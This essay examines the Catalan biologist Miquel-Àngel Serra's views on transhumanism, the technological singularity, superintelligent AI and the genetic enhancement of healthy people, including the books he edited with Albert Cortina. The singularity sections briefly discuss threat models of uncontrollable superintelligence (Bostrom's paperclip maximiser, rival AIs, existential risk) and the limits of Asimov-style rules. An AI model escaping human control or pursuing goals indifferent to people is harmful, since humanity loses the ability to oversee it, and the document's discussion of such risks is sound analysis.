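# Miquel-Àngel Serra on the singularity, transhumanism and posthuman futures

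## Serra's career and the books he edited with Albert Cortina

Miquel-Àngel Serra Beltrán (Barcelona, 1961) is a Catalan biologist and research manager who writes on the ethics of technologies that could alter human beings. He became known in public debate through three books that he edited in 2015 and 2016 with Albert Cortina, a lawyer and urban planner. The books deal with transhumanism, a movement which holds that people may, or should, use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Serra wants medicine to use these technologies against disease, but he opposes most of the transhumanist programme. He objects to enhancing healthy people, especially by changing genes that their descendants would inherit, and he fears that a rich minority would keep the benefits for itself.

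The subject had drawn little discussion in Spain before Serra and Cortina took it up. In *Un món nou, una humanitat nova?*, the physicist David Jou credits them with stimulating the Catalan debate in the autumn of 2013.

Serra trained as a biochemist. In his biographical note to the article *Human enhancement and functional diversity*, he writes that he received his doctorate from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 1992. The editors of the Catalan theology magazine Temes d'Avui (2017) name the Universitat de Barcelona instead. His own note is the better authority, and a biography prepared by the Colombian university UMNG for a bioethics congress agrees with it.

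From 1988 to 2002 Serra worked on environmental toxicology and human health at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. He then became dean of health sciences at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya in Barcelona, where he also taught molecular and cell biology and belonged to the bioethics centre. In 2005 he moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra as research manager of its neuropharmacology laboratory, and his later note again gives an address at Ispra. He therefore writes about genetics and drugs as a life scientist, but about artificial intelligence as an informed reader who has done no research of his own in the field.

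### The vocabulary

Serra and Cortina defined their terms most concisely in a joint essay for El País (2016). A *transhuman* is a person partly changed by technology, somewhere between present humans and posthumans. A *posthuman* is a possible future being whose abilities so far exceed ours that it would no longer clearly count as human.

Serra and Cortina define *human enhancement*, in Spanish *mejoramiento humano*, as the temporary or permanent improvement of human traits by technology. The definition doesn't mention illness, but they immediately add that the aim is no longer to cure the sick but to boost the healthy. Their examples are chips under the skin that open doors and reveal the wearer's location, prostheses that give unusual powers, gene editing with CRISPR, drugs or electromagnetic stimulation for memory, and stem cells that regenerate old or damaged tissue. Some of these are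 clearly medicine, and Serra himself calls the results of regenerative medicine desirable. Readers of the joint texts therefore have to check whether each objection concerns the technique itself or only its use on healthy people.

The technologies behind transhumanism are known as NBIC (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science), a grouping based on the assumption that they are converging. Their convergence, together with progress in AI, is supposed to lead to the *technological singularity*, a predicted point at which these technologies change the world faster and further than people can foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Cortina and Serra treat as the movement's main prophet, expects it in 2045.

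Cortina and Serra sum up the transhumanist programme in three pillars. *Superintelligence* usually means an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In their version, people would merge with such an intellect and gain its abilities. They associate *superlongevity* with Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, who argues that society has its priorities wrong and should start trying to prevent the enormous number of deaths that ageing causes. They draw on the philosopher David Pearce for *superwellbeing*. He wants first to eliminate suffering and then to secure abundance and happiness for everyone.

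Serra and Cortina consider projects of "cybernetic immortality" utopian, and they describe Pearce's goal as a new earthly paradise. The scheme is useful, but it groups the work of people with separate projects into one programme. Someone could agree with de Grey about ageing, for example, without wanting to merge with a machine.

### *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*

The first book began at Poblet, a Cistercian monastery in Catalonia, where Serra and Cortina attended an international workshop on human enhancement in June 2013. In *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, Cortina and Serra (2015) name Gennaro Auletta as the workshop's teacher and thank the prior, Lluc Torcal, for his theological guidance there. In an interview with La Vanguardia (*Albert Cortina*, 2015), Cortina recalled that he and Serra decided in September 2013 to open a debate for the general public in a widely read newspaper.

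On 29 September 2013 the Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia* printed a pair of articles across two pages of its "Temas de debate" section. Cortina wrote the longer one, on the singularity. He set out Kurzweil's forecast and asked whether a networked world would end in a democracy of collective intelligence or in "cybernetic totalitarianism". In the shorter companion piece, barely two pages in the book, Serra argued that enhancement puts our existence as a species at risk. The philosopher Sandra Ruiz, who reviewed the book (Ruiz 2015, in *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*), describes the pair as two experts' answers to the question of the title. Both men worried about domination by a few posthumans and appealed to human dignity, and neither argued for transhumanism, so their answers were not opposed.

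The discussion that followed on the newspaper's website became Debate 3.0. Over twelve months, 213 people contributed 223 texts, from a few lines to several pages long. Fragmenta, a Barcelona publisher, published them all in a book in March 2015. The debate fills some 450 of its roughly 525 pages. The editors gave their royalties to a Catalan foundation that supports people with intellectual disabilities.

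Salvador Simó Algado, an occupational therapist at the University of Vic, replied three days after the articles appeared. He wrote that fifty thousand people die every day while the rest of us look away, and that we should prevent those deaths before aspiring to live for ever. The geographer Jaume Busquets saw more continuity with the past. He argued that people have extended their bodies since the first crude tools, though the extensions now go inwards, as far as the brain. Cortina had written that love and altruism drive human evolution, and Busquets answered that hatred and selfishness are also part of our natural design.

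The two contributors who disagree most are Jordi Serra del Pino and Jordi Pigem, both of whom Cortina later quoted at length in a conference paper, *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica* (Cortina, 2015). Serra del Pino, a foresight specialist whom Cortina cites simply as "Serra" (he is not Miquel-Àngel Serra), thought that the first posthuman life might already exist in the form of computer viruses. He argued that evolution favours whatever handles complexity and information best and organises itself best, so artificial life would have more potential than *Homo sapiens*. If posthumans ever appeared, they would be the dominant species on Earth. As for whether they would have souls, he did not yet know whether humans do. Pigem, a philosopher, called artificial intelligence an oxymoron, because machines calculate prodigiously but true intelligence belongs to living things. The two are partly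 discussing different things, since Serra del Pino ranks systems by what they can do, while Pigem uses "intelligence" for something that no performance would establish.

The editors ended the book with a chapter of questions instead of conclusions. Ruiz counts 250 of them, arranged under 51 keywords in alphabetical order. At the book's launch in Barcelona, Serra read out number 94, on whether human beings can, for the first time in history, direct their own genetic evolution, which some people had attributed to chance and others to Providence. The wording accommodates both believers and unbelievers, which suits a chapter meant for use in schools, professional colleges, companies and religious groups.

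The book, a collection of newspaper comments, reached a third edition in 2021. Frontiere (2020) still quoted both of the original articles seven years after they appeared.

Ruiz praised the originality of turning a web debate into a printed book and found the keywords valuable, but complained that with so many contributors, the same idea keeps coming back. Xavier Vilella, reviewing the book in Temes d'Avui, was warmer. He called the opening articles clear and concise and admired the bibliography. Both reviews came from circles close to the book's editors, since Ruiz belonged to the Catholic University of Valencia and Vilella's review appeared in an issue that also carried an article by each editor of the book.

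Neither reviewer asked whether the debate was balanced. Ruiz lists architects, nurses, geologists, lawyers, artists and engineers, who wrote as Buddhists, Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Sufis, Bahá'ís or non-believers. Despite this variety, the contributors leaned one way on transhumanism. None of the nine people who open the debate argues for the transhumanist programme. The passages Cortina took from the debate for his conference paper contain no such argument either, and he drew the paper's transhumanist views from Kurzweil, Pearce and the movement's own declaration. Ruiz's list of the nine most frequent themes includes the gap between rich and poor, the question of who would set limits, the loss of contact with nature, and the danger to dignity and freedom. It contains no argument for enhancing the healthy, although she notes that everyone accepted the positive role of new technology.

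How the contributors were recruited may explain this. Jou writes that the debate continued by asking a couple of hundred people for their opinions. Several contributors clearly knew the editors already. Francisco Martín Ruiz, of the Fundación de Cultura Islámica, refers in his comment to what "we" were saying about Hollywood last time. Torcal, the Jesuit Xavier Melloni and the environmental consultant Josep Maria Mallarach all contributed, and the acknowledgements name them as people whose thinking had helped the editors. Debate 3.0 is a good record of what an educated circle, largely Catalan and often religious, thought of transhumanism in 2013 and 2014. But it represents the case for transhumanism poorly, and the number of sceptics in it does not strengthen their arguments.

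### *Humanidad∞*

Serra and Cortina turned to specialists for their next book, whose title reads aloud as "infinite humanity". It grew out of *Singularidad Tecnológica, Mejoramiento Humano y Neuroeducación* (2015), a summer course they directed in Santander from 2 to 4 September 2015 at the Universidad Internacional Menéndez Pelayo (UIMP), a Spanish public university best known for such courses. Each of the three days had its own theme and became one part of the book.

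The first part of *Humanidad Infinita* (Cortina and Serra, 2016) is about the singularity. Cortina opens it with a survey of transhumanism and its three pillars. Chapters on AI follow from Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI in Spain, and Eduardo Fernández, a telecommunications engineer working in Silicon Valley. The two disagree about whether the singularity will arrive. The philosopher and theologian Francesc Torralba then examines transhumanism as a philosophy, an ideology or a possible new religion, and contrasts human fragility with the urge to improve.

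Serra's contribution opens the part on enhancement. The geneticist Nicolás Jouve then traces a line from eugenics to modern biotechnology and argues that some transhumanist proposals draw on a recent history of attacks on human life and dignity. Elena Postigo, an early Spanish scholar of transhumanist philosophy, discusses freedom, justice and responsibility to future generations. The biologist Ricard Solé also spoke at Santander, on synthetic life, but the volume does not include his lecture.

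The last part, on neuroeducation, is somewhat separate from the rest of the book. Neuroeducation is the attempt to improve teaching and learning using findings about the brain. José Ignacio Murillo compares it with *paideia*, the classical Greek ideal of education. Francisco Mora writes about emotion in learning, and Jon Andoni Duñabeitia and Yuriem Fernández write about bilingualism. Fabricio Ballarini describes classroom experiments in which novelty helped schoolchildren to remember. None of this depends on a singularity, but it gives the editors an example of improving people by means that nobody calls transhumanist, which may be why they included it.

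Serra's chapter, *Mejoramiento humano en el tercer milenio*, subtitled "myths and realities", runs from page 155 to page 200 and is the longest of the eleven. According to the introduction, Serra defines enhancement, surveys existing, emerging and hypothetical technologies in five fields (genetic, organic, pharmacological, cognitive and artificial intelligence), and sets out benefits as well as risks. In the epilogue the editors stress the "immense" power to heal of genetics, regenerative medicine, pharmacology, cybernetics, microelectronics and cognitive neuroscience, and add that Serra follows the researchers' own judgment of the limits and points out improper uses. Serra co-signed both summaries, so their praise carries little weight, but their emphasis differs from that of his newspaper writing, which was mainly about the end of the species. He spent much of the chapter on what the same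 tools could do for vulnerable people.

This book contains more disagreement than *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, mainly because of Fernández, whom the editors describe as a techno-optimist. Its framing is still not neutral. In his prologue, César Nombela, then rector of the university, declares that the debate leaves no room for neutral positions and that nothing contrary to human dignity is acceptable. He also doubts that the grander proposals are feasible, arguing that steering a whole human life, including its spiritual faculties, is a different matter from intervening in the early development of a mammal.

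A third book, *Singulares*, also appeared in 2016. It is about the ethics of emerging technologies for people with functional diversity, the term Spanish disability activists proposed in 2005 to replace "disability".

### Telling Serra from Cortina

Serra and Cortina signed so much together that readers easily credit one with the other's views. Ruiz, for instance, lists the titles of both newspaper articles under Cortina's name. Comparing the texts helps show who contributed what. The joint essay for El País takes its account of Kurzweil almost word for word from Cortina's 2013 article, and its account of the three pillars from his Santander paper. It was also Cortina who explained the pillars when El Mundo (2015) interviewed the pair. Serra's article is the source of the essay's central question, whether we are ready for such a change or would rather conserve our genetic heritage and remain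 human with our dignity intact.

Cortina proposes a worldview he calls "advanced humanism". In the Santander paper he says that human beings have a conscious nature and a transcendent essence, and that they evolve biologically, culturally, technologically and spiritually under a dynamic natural law. He says we ought to perfect the whole "human project". From Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'* he takes the idea of an integral ecology, which treats environmental and social problems as connected. He hopes to reconcile the technological outlook with the wish to conserve human biology, and he even wonders whether future advances might connect life on Earth with conscious life elsewhere. But his argument rests on a metaphysics that he asserts and hardly defends. The paper offers little to persuade readers who do not already believe that evolution moves towards the Spirit, as Cortina put it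 in 2013.

At the launch of *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* on 23 March 2015, Serra called it praiseworthy and legitimate to improve the condition of people in a position of weakness, for example because of illness (Serra, 2015, *Presentació del llibre ¿Humanos o posthumanos?*). He urged his listeners to cooperate so that everyone could better their present situation, and to leave alone the unnecessary improvements that would make us posthuman. He also doubted that posthumans would be happy. Drawing on the philosopher Norbert Bilbeny's idea that the aspiration to happiness compensates us for being mortal, he asked what compensation an immortal could need. This argument is weak, because even if mortality explains why people long for happiness, it does not follow that immortal beings would have to do without it.

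The same speech shows that Serra also drew on religion, so the contrast between him and Cortina is not simply one of science and religion. Serra said that improvement is legitimate provided that the person respects himself, other human beings and nature and is, above all, open to the Spirit. He delivered the speech alone, so this condition is his own. The introduction he wrote with Cortina for *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* opens by declaring that life evolves "from transcendence" and aspires to unite with it, and closes by expressing hope in the Spirit. Cortina repeated the opening declaration almost unchanged as his own at Santander.

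The language fits the settings in which it was used. The project started in a monastery, and Serra continued to write for Catholic readers, including in an article for Temes d'Avui on scientific limits and bioethics. In El País, which has a general readership, he and Cortina based their appeal on liberty, equality and fraternity and on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, without mentioning the Spirit.

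Advanced humanism fails without its belief in transcendence, whereas most of what Serra says would hold without his religious clause, because he argues chiefly from risk, equality and the interests of later generations. In his own article in Catalan, Serra concludes that before people decide on a technology, they should weigh its risks and benefits, and the life and dignity of those it might help or harm. It is less clear whether his appeals to human nature and inalienable dignity depend on religion, since a secular reader can accept the terms and still ask what grounds them.

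In the epilogue to *Humanidad∞*, Cortina and Serra describe advanced humanism as Cortina's own answer to transhumanism, and when they write of perfecting the human project in openness to transcendence, they add "in the opinion of Albert Cortina". Cortina developed the idea alone in a 2017 book, which the Catholic news site Aleteia presented under the headline *Humanismo avanzado, la propuesta para contrarrestar el posthumanismo* (2017). Serra returned to people with functional diversity and the editing of inherited genes in *Human enhancement and functional diversity* (2022), an article for the Valencian science journal *Mètode*.

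## The technological singularity and superintelligent AI

Serra doubts that the technological singularity will come when transhumanists expect it, and at times he has doubted that it will come at all, but he still wants people to debate it now. In the epilogue to *Humanidad∞*, Cortina and Serra argue that society must become aware of transhumanism's aspirations and discuss them widely, whether or not those aspirations are illusory. They say this in almost the same words in their joint newspaper essay of January 2016. A year earlier, in the introduction to *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, they had given a reason for the urgency, complaining that experts and powerful groups were pursuing these projects while most citizens knew nothing about them.

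### How far off

In their joint newspaper essay, Serra and Cortina always attribute the forecast of a singularity to Kurzweil and the transhumanist movement, and offer no date or probability of their own. They go a little further in the epilogue. Citing Ramón López de Mántaras's chapter, they say that "strong" AI, meaning a machine with a real mind, is still distant, but they find it worrying because of what it would mean for future generations. They also thought that machines might soon pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to be mistaken for a person in written conversation, and they expected upheaval in democracy and the job market.

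Serra was blunter when he wrote alone. In *El repte de transformar l’ésser humà* (2019), an article for the Catalan site Quadern de les Idees, he judged that we are far from copying the human brain into a non-biological medium or having general AIs that surpass us, and that we may never get there. In his 2022 *Mètode* article, he repeated that we are far from both but didn't add that we may never get there. He had submitted that article in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He relied on López de Mántaras both times, so the milder wording probably doesn't mean he had changed his mind.

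In the 2019 article, Serra also suggested that transhumanists might set dates such as 2045 because they have unlimited faith in technology, an unsatisfied longing for transcendence, or simply a fear of suffering and death. This may be true of some of them, but their motives don't determine whether the forecast is correct.

In *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano*, Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, disputes Kurzweil's forecast of the singularity. He explains that Kurzweil generalises from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Diéguez objects that no physical cause requires the doubling to continue, and that every known case of exponential growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil answers that when one technology stalls, another takes over. His forecast still requires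 growth to continue until machines have transformed human life, and Diéguez finds no argument for this beyond Kurzweil's confidence in his own law. Diéguez also doubts that more computing power alone would produce intelligence. He accepts that these objections do not prove superintelligence impossible.

Serra expects rapid change, despite his doubts about the date. He spoke at a study day in Barcelona whose proceedings appeared as *Intel·ligència artificial i transhumanisme* (2017). In the abstract of his talk, he himself predicts that AI, robotics, molecular biology and other emerging technologies will produce a radically different world within a few decades, one we can't imagine now. This is close to the usual definition of the singularity, but it leaves out the parts of Kurzweil's forecast that Serra doubts, which are the merger of people with machines and an intelligence that keeps improving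 itself.

### López de Mántaras and Fernández

Serra bases his doubt on the work of López de Mántaras, who founded and directed the AI research institute of Spain's national research council. In *Towards artificial intelligence*, López de Mántaras (2018) separates two distinctions that people often confuse. *Specific* AI performs one kind of task, while *general* AI would have roughly the range of a human being. *Weak* AI carries out tasks that require intelligence when people do them, while *strong* AI, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, would actually be a mind. A strong AI would have to be general, but a general AI needn't be strong, because it could behave intelligently in every field without having mental states. In 2018 López de Mántaras held that every AI built so far was both specific and weak. For example, a master-level chess program couldn't play draughts, whereas a human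 chess player can use what she knows of one game to learn the other.

López de Mántaras argued that machines lacked common sense, the knowledge that people pick up from living in the world. He gave examples at the Barcelona study day. If someone sticks a needle into an apple and pulls it out, we all know that the hole is in the apple. An image-recognition system had mistaken a boy's toothbrush for a baseball bat, because the internet has many more photographs of boys with bats. Google Translate could put "the electrician is working" into Spanish correctly, but when he added "that came to fix the telephone" after "the electrician", it translated "working" with the verb used for a machine that functions. Nobody could type in all the missing knowledge, because it is endless. A machine would have to acquire it through experience, as children do, and he thought that this required a body.

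Serra also argued that artificial neural networks are crude models of neurons and leave out the glial cells, which also play a part in cognition. He therefore saw "little foundation" for predicting a singularity within twenty years. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a brain, but a much weaker reason to doubt that someone will soon build a general AI in some other way, which his own distinction allows. His argument from common sense is better because he named things that machines couldn't do and that anyone could check again later.

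His distinction also shows a flaw in the epilogue, where Serra and Cortina worry about *strong* AI. General ability would be enough for a machine to replace workers or escape human control, even if it had no mind. Serra avoids this mistake in his later articles, where he writes of general intelligences that surpass ours.

According to *La singularitat tecnològica i el somni transhumanista*, published in Revista Idees, the common belief that general AI will never arrive comes from a dualist tradition, which holds that people have an immaterial part and that intelligence can't exist without it. Nobody has proved either claim. López de Mántaras doesn't need to assume them. Serra contrasts transhumanist materialism with other views of human nature, but he never argues that machines are limited because they lack a soul, and he cites an AI researcher for his forecast.

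Fernández, the Silicon Valley engineer, took the opposite side in *Humanidad∞*. According to the editors' summary, he is convinced that society will reach the singularity and that "good" and "bad" versions of AI will then coexist. He describes a war between clans of AIs and a "fourth sector" of the economy that would run on altruism and abandon the classical theory of paid work. UIMP's programme for the Santander course lists him in a debate with López de Mántaras and Torralba on the first afternoon, chaired by Cortina.

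Cortina and Serra call Fernández's picture both worrying and exciting, but they report his conviction without his reasons for it. The rival AIs he describes do raise a problem that López de Mántaras's argument doesn't cover. If several groups build powerful systems, one group's success in making its own system safe won't make the others harmless. Serra never addressed this problem, and in 2022 he cited López de Mántaras's chapter but not Fernández's.

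### Joining minds to machines

Serra spoke about connecting brains to computers in an interview he and Cortina gave El Mundo in November 2015, published that year as *La tecnología nos hará inmortales*. The interview mixes his opinions with his explanations of what transhumanists believe. The headline, "technology will make us immortal", is a transhumanist promise he doesn't share. The journalist dates Kurzweil's singularity to 2024, but Kurzweil's own date is 2045.

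Serra was explaining to a newspaper what a posthuman is supposed to be when he described a being, part natural and part artificial, that is "more perfect" and so superior that nobody could confuse it with a human. Cortina had written almost the same words in his 2013 article, where he introduced them as the transhumanist view. Serra's description is the most misleading passage because, out of context, it sounds like a prediction and even like praise.

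His own forecast in the interview was more modest. He noted that medicine already had contact lenses that measure glucose, bionic limbs and 3D-printed replacement organs, and he could easily imagine healthy people getting similar implants to gain new abilities. Leonard Kleinrock, an internet pioneer, had told the same newspaper that the internet would become a worldwide nervous system, with its hardware built into everything, including the human body. If that happened, Serra said, it would be "the end of the culture of effort", because people would get all their knowledge from the network. He saw this as only partly a loss, because the brain would be free to look for new answers and acquire new skills, and would develop new functions as a result.

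"The end of the culture of effort" is an overstatement, because someone with an encyclopaedia in her head would still have to work to follow a proof or weigh two conflicting accounts of a war. Serra's own comparison is more careful. We use computers to write, he said, but we mustn't forget to teach children to write by hand. The danger here is that people lose an ability because a machine has made it unnecessary, and then can't do without the machine.

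He also asked for a guarantee that people's capacity to deliberate would stay intact, so that they could decide freely. In his own 2013 article he had warned that changes to neurons and behaviour might alter how we deliberate and so compromise our freedom. This worry is especially serious with brain implants, because the person has to judge the implant with the faculty it may have changed. If she says she is happy with it, the implant may have produced her satisfaction. But Serra doesn't explain how anyone would check that deliberation is intact. Education and medication also change how people deliberate, often for the better, so a rule based on his demand would have to define which changes count as interference.

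### Friendly AI and Asimov's laws

In the El Mundo interview, Serra also offered his only proposal for making AI safe. In the journalist's paraphrase, he said that some famous people supported designing "friendly AI", which would be intrinsically kind and humane and follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

Friendly AI and Asimov's laws are separate ideas. Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a system whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. Asimov's laws are rules for the robots in his science fiction of the 1940s. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Friendly AI depends on getting the machine's goals right, whereas the laws restrict its conduct whatever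 its goals are.

Fixed laws are a weak safeguard because someone has to interpret them. Suppose a healthy woman asks a robot surgeon for a brain implant. Kurzweil would call the operation a benefit, but Serra might well call it a harm, and the robot would have to decide who is right before it could apply the first law. That law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, which gives it grounds for stopping people from smoking or climbing mountains. This is hard to reconcile with Serra's demand for free decisions. Many of Asimov's own stories are about the laws going wrong.

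Diéguez draws a bleaker conclusion from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. A machine whose only goal was to make as many paper clips as possible could destroy us out of indifference. Diéguez thinks we could not control a superintelligence unless it had somehow internalised respect for human interests, and he doubts that anyone could instil this in a system whose body, history and emotions, if it had any, were so unlike ours. If he is right, "friendly AI" is the correct aim, but the idea doesn't include a way to achieve it. He would rather restrict AI to specific tasks and permanently abandon general AI. López de Mántaras also starts from the difference between human and machine intelligence, and concludes that no machine should make completely autonomous decisions.

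The interview's list of supporters is unreliable. It names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Paul Allen, Jeff Hawkins, John Holland, Jaron Lanier and Gordon Moore. Diéguez notes that Moore, the author of Moore's law, has said he thinks the singularity will never happen. Allen co-wrote a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. A sceptic could still want AI to be friendly, but the interview includes no statement from any of the seven supporting friendly AI, let alone Asimov's laws. The passage is a paraphrase, so the mistake may be the journalist's as much as Serra's.

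Serra found better support in the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, circulated at its first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Hawking and Musk signed it. According to Serra, the letter called for extensive research to maximise the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls, so it didn't assume that anyone already knew how to make AI safe. He lists self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs as short-term concerns. His long-term concerns include existential risk from general AI and superintelligence, the risk that they destroy humanity, but he gives it only one sentence. Later in the article he calls it irresponsible to edit inherited genes in the clinic before scientists have settled the safety questions, but he doesn't ask for comparable restraint from the people building general AI.

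Six weeks after Serra's 2019 article, the same site published *La distracció d’una intel·ligència artificial sobrehumana* (2019), which treats the question of superhuman AI as a distraction because the way we frame a question highlights some things and hides others. Serra's two lists are a fair answer to this objection, since he also considered the nearer problems.

### The forecast in late 2026

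Serra seems to have made no public statement on AI since 2022. His biography for a Colombian bioethics congress, *Miquel Ángel Serra Beltrán* (2024), lists AI among the subjects he has published on but doesn't give his view of it. His claim that we are "still far" from AI that surpasses us now looks much less convincing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture was a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified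 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The singularity depends on this kind of feedback, though a doubled pace at one company is still far from a runaway intelligence.

López de Mántaras's assessment has changed less than the technology. In *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022) he called the intelligence of AI systems very limited and specific, and in *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2024) he still classed all current AI as specific. In the abstract of his 2026 lecture *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, he maintains that today's systems have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called skills without comprehension, and that understanding the world requires a body. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't refute this view, because the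 view is about understanding. But it no longer supports Serra's forecast about machines surpassing us, because they can do that in one field after another whether or not they understand anything.

The other half of Serra's forecast still stands, since nobody has emulated, transferred or copied a human brain. He mentioned brain copying and superior AI in the same sentence, but they have turned out to be separate problems. Developers built the AI of 2026 by training models on huge amounts of data, without reproducing a brain. This is also awkward for Kurzweil, whose plan for keeping up with machines included copying our minds into them. People may have to live with superior machines long before they could merge with one, which makes Serra's call for debate more urgent than his own forecast did.

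## Human dignity and the genetic enhancement of healthy people

At the Barcelona study day in March 2017, Serra said that modifying the human genome could improve the lives of people who need medical treatment, but that trying to improve healthy people raised "grave doubts". The quotation appears in the proceedings, *Intel·ligència artificial i transhumanisme*. Most of his ethics depends on this distinction between therapy and enhancement, and the programme of a 2021 congress at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria lists a talk by him devoted entirely to it.

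### Therapy or enhancement?

In his *Mètode* article, Serra adds a condition to the definition of enhancement he shared with Cortina. The intervention must be intended to give people a capability they did not have before, whether or not they are ill.

His examples are clearer than his definition. In the 2013 newspaper article, which Cortina and Serra reprinted in their first book, he welcomed regenerative medicine and robotics. He contrasted them with bionic people whose chips would let them communicate mentally with supercomputers or androids, and with perfectly doped super-athletes who would outrun Usain Bolt. In his 2019 article for Quadern de les Idees, he wanted researchers to use gene editing against disease, as some were already doing for certain cancers and rare disorders, but he opposed "designing" embryos with the "best" genes.

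A new capability doesn't distinguish the two groups. A cochlear implant gives a child born deaf an ability she never had, and a vaccine gives a healthy person resistance she lacked, yet most doctors would call both medicine. In 2017 Serra wrote of people who *need* medical treatment, which is a better test, but someone still has to decide what counts as a need. Transhumanists regard ageing as a disease, and if they are right, slowing it is therapy. Serra replies that nobody can avoid death, but that doesn't settle whether ageing is a disease.

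The philosopher Julian Savulescu distinguishes three kinds of intervention, according to *La dignidad humana frente al transhumanismo* (Morales Aguilera, 2025): treating disease, raising someone's IQ from 100 to 140, which stays within the human range, and raising it above 200, which does not. Serra groups the last two together as enhancement, but his main argument, that humans would disappear as a species, applies only to changes that go beyond the human range. Raising someone's IQ to 140 would not make them posthuman, since many people already have an IQ that high.

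The distinction between treatment and enhancement is still useful even though some cases are hard to classify, since correcting a mutation that causes a painful disease is plainly different from breeding a faster sprinter. But Serra still has to explain why enhancement is wrong.

### Dignity and the end of the species

Serra put much of his 2013 argument as questions. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

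1. The enhancement that transhumanists promote would, in the long run, make human beings as they now are disappear, perhaps after a period of submission to posthumans.
2. We ought to conserve our genetic heritage and remain human, with our inalienable dignity.
3. Therefore, we ought not to allow this kind of enhancement.

The second premise joins two claims, but someone can value human dignity without thinking that it depends on the present human genome. The word "inalienable" even counts against Serra here, because if nobody can lose their dignity, an altered gene can't remove it. To reach his conclusion, he needs a further premise, either that only beings with our present biology have dignity or that altering this biology is in itself disrespectful.

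Serra came closest to supplying one in his speech at La Pedrera in March 2015, when he spoke of the "intrinsic and ultimate" purpose of the human being and asked that technology always respect people's biological identity. If human nature has a built-in purpose, changing that nature might frustrate the purpose. But Serra didn't argue that such a purpose exists, and in 2022 he acknowledged that whether changing human nature is ethical depends on one's view of it. Diéguez, for example, rejects a fixed human essence. He told the journalist Eva Catalán, in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, that evolutionary biology gives the idea little support. He wants neither a free market in enhancement nor a total ban, but clear criteria that society agrees on and revises as technology and attitudes change.

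*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers the dignity argument. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, an inalienable right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which people possess to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that infants, disabled people or the unenhanced would lose status if we stopped treating human beings as unique. Bostrom replies that respect is not a fixed quantity. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it from anyone else. If Bostrom is right, Serra is wrong to claim that people must choose between becoming posthuman and keeping their dignity.

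Morales Aguilera rejects posthuman dignity, appealing to justice and to the idea of the gift. Bostrom had already answered a version of the gift argument from the bioethicist Leon Kass, who asks us to respect the special gift of our own nature. Bostrom replies that cancer, malaria and dementia are also gifts of nature, and that we rightly refuse them. His reply refutes any general rule that what is natural is good, but it doesn't show that we should refuse every natural limit.

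Bostrom is less convincing on whether posthumans would respect *us*. At La Pedrera, Serra feared that they would subject humans, as inferior and mortal beings, to their own desires. Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already band together and kill the shortest 10%, but in a well-organised society they don't. However, height gives people very little power, while posthumans would by definition have a great deal. Bostrom makes an exception for a being, or a small group, able to take over the planet, and says that its creator would have to make sure it was humane. His reassurance therefore covers moderate enhancement, but Serra's fear is reasonable if the gap in power is very large.

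In the speech Serra also said that transhumanists intervene expressly to produce a new species, and in the abstract of his 2017 talk he called the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* the greatest risk of their programme. Bostrom thinks two separate species are unlikely and expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who have none. Diéguez accepts that a new species is possible in principle. With a safe technology, which doesn't yet exist, genetic changes could produce people who could have children only with one another. But he adds that every species has a beginning and an end, and that ours will turn into another one anyway if it goes on evolving.

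Suppose parents choose small genetic changes over many generations, until their descendants could no longer have children with someone alive today. Nobody dies early, and every generation brings up the next. It is misleading to call both this and the death of the dinosaurs after an asteroid strike "extinction". To object to this gradual change, Serra must assume that losing the human form is bad even when no human being suffers as a result.

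Serra could make a better reply, that such a change would be voluntary only for the parents. The child inherits the result, and a long series of separate choices may produce an outcome that nobody chose. Bostrom answers that no child chooses her genes in any case, and that Mother Nature, if she were a real parent, would be "in jail for child abuse and murder". Serra ends the 2013 article by warning that humans may start to play dice with their own species, but ordinary conception also depends on chance. One difference is that an unlucky natural combination harms one child, whereas doctors who trusted a faulty edit might repeat it in thousands of embryos.

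### Cooperation and happiness

Serra also argues that humans succeeded in evolution through cooperation rather than selfishness. Enhancement threatens that success only if it is selfish or makes people selfish, and he shows neither. He opens the 2013 article with Albert Camus's remark that man is the only creature who refuses to be what he is. A transhumanist could take this remark as a motto, and Serra himself credits the refusal with the success of our species.

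In the 2017 abstract he adds that cooperation has let humans transform their surroundings in their own favour, often at the expense of other species. This gives him a better argument than the one about selfishness, because posthumans could cooperate with one another as well as we do and still treat us as we have treated other animals.

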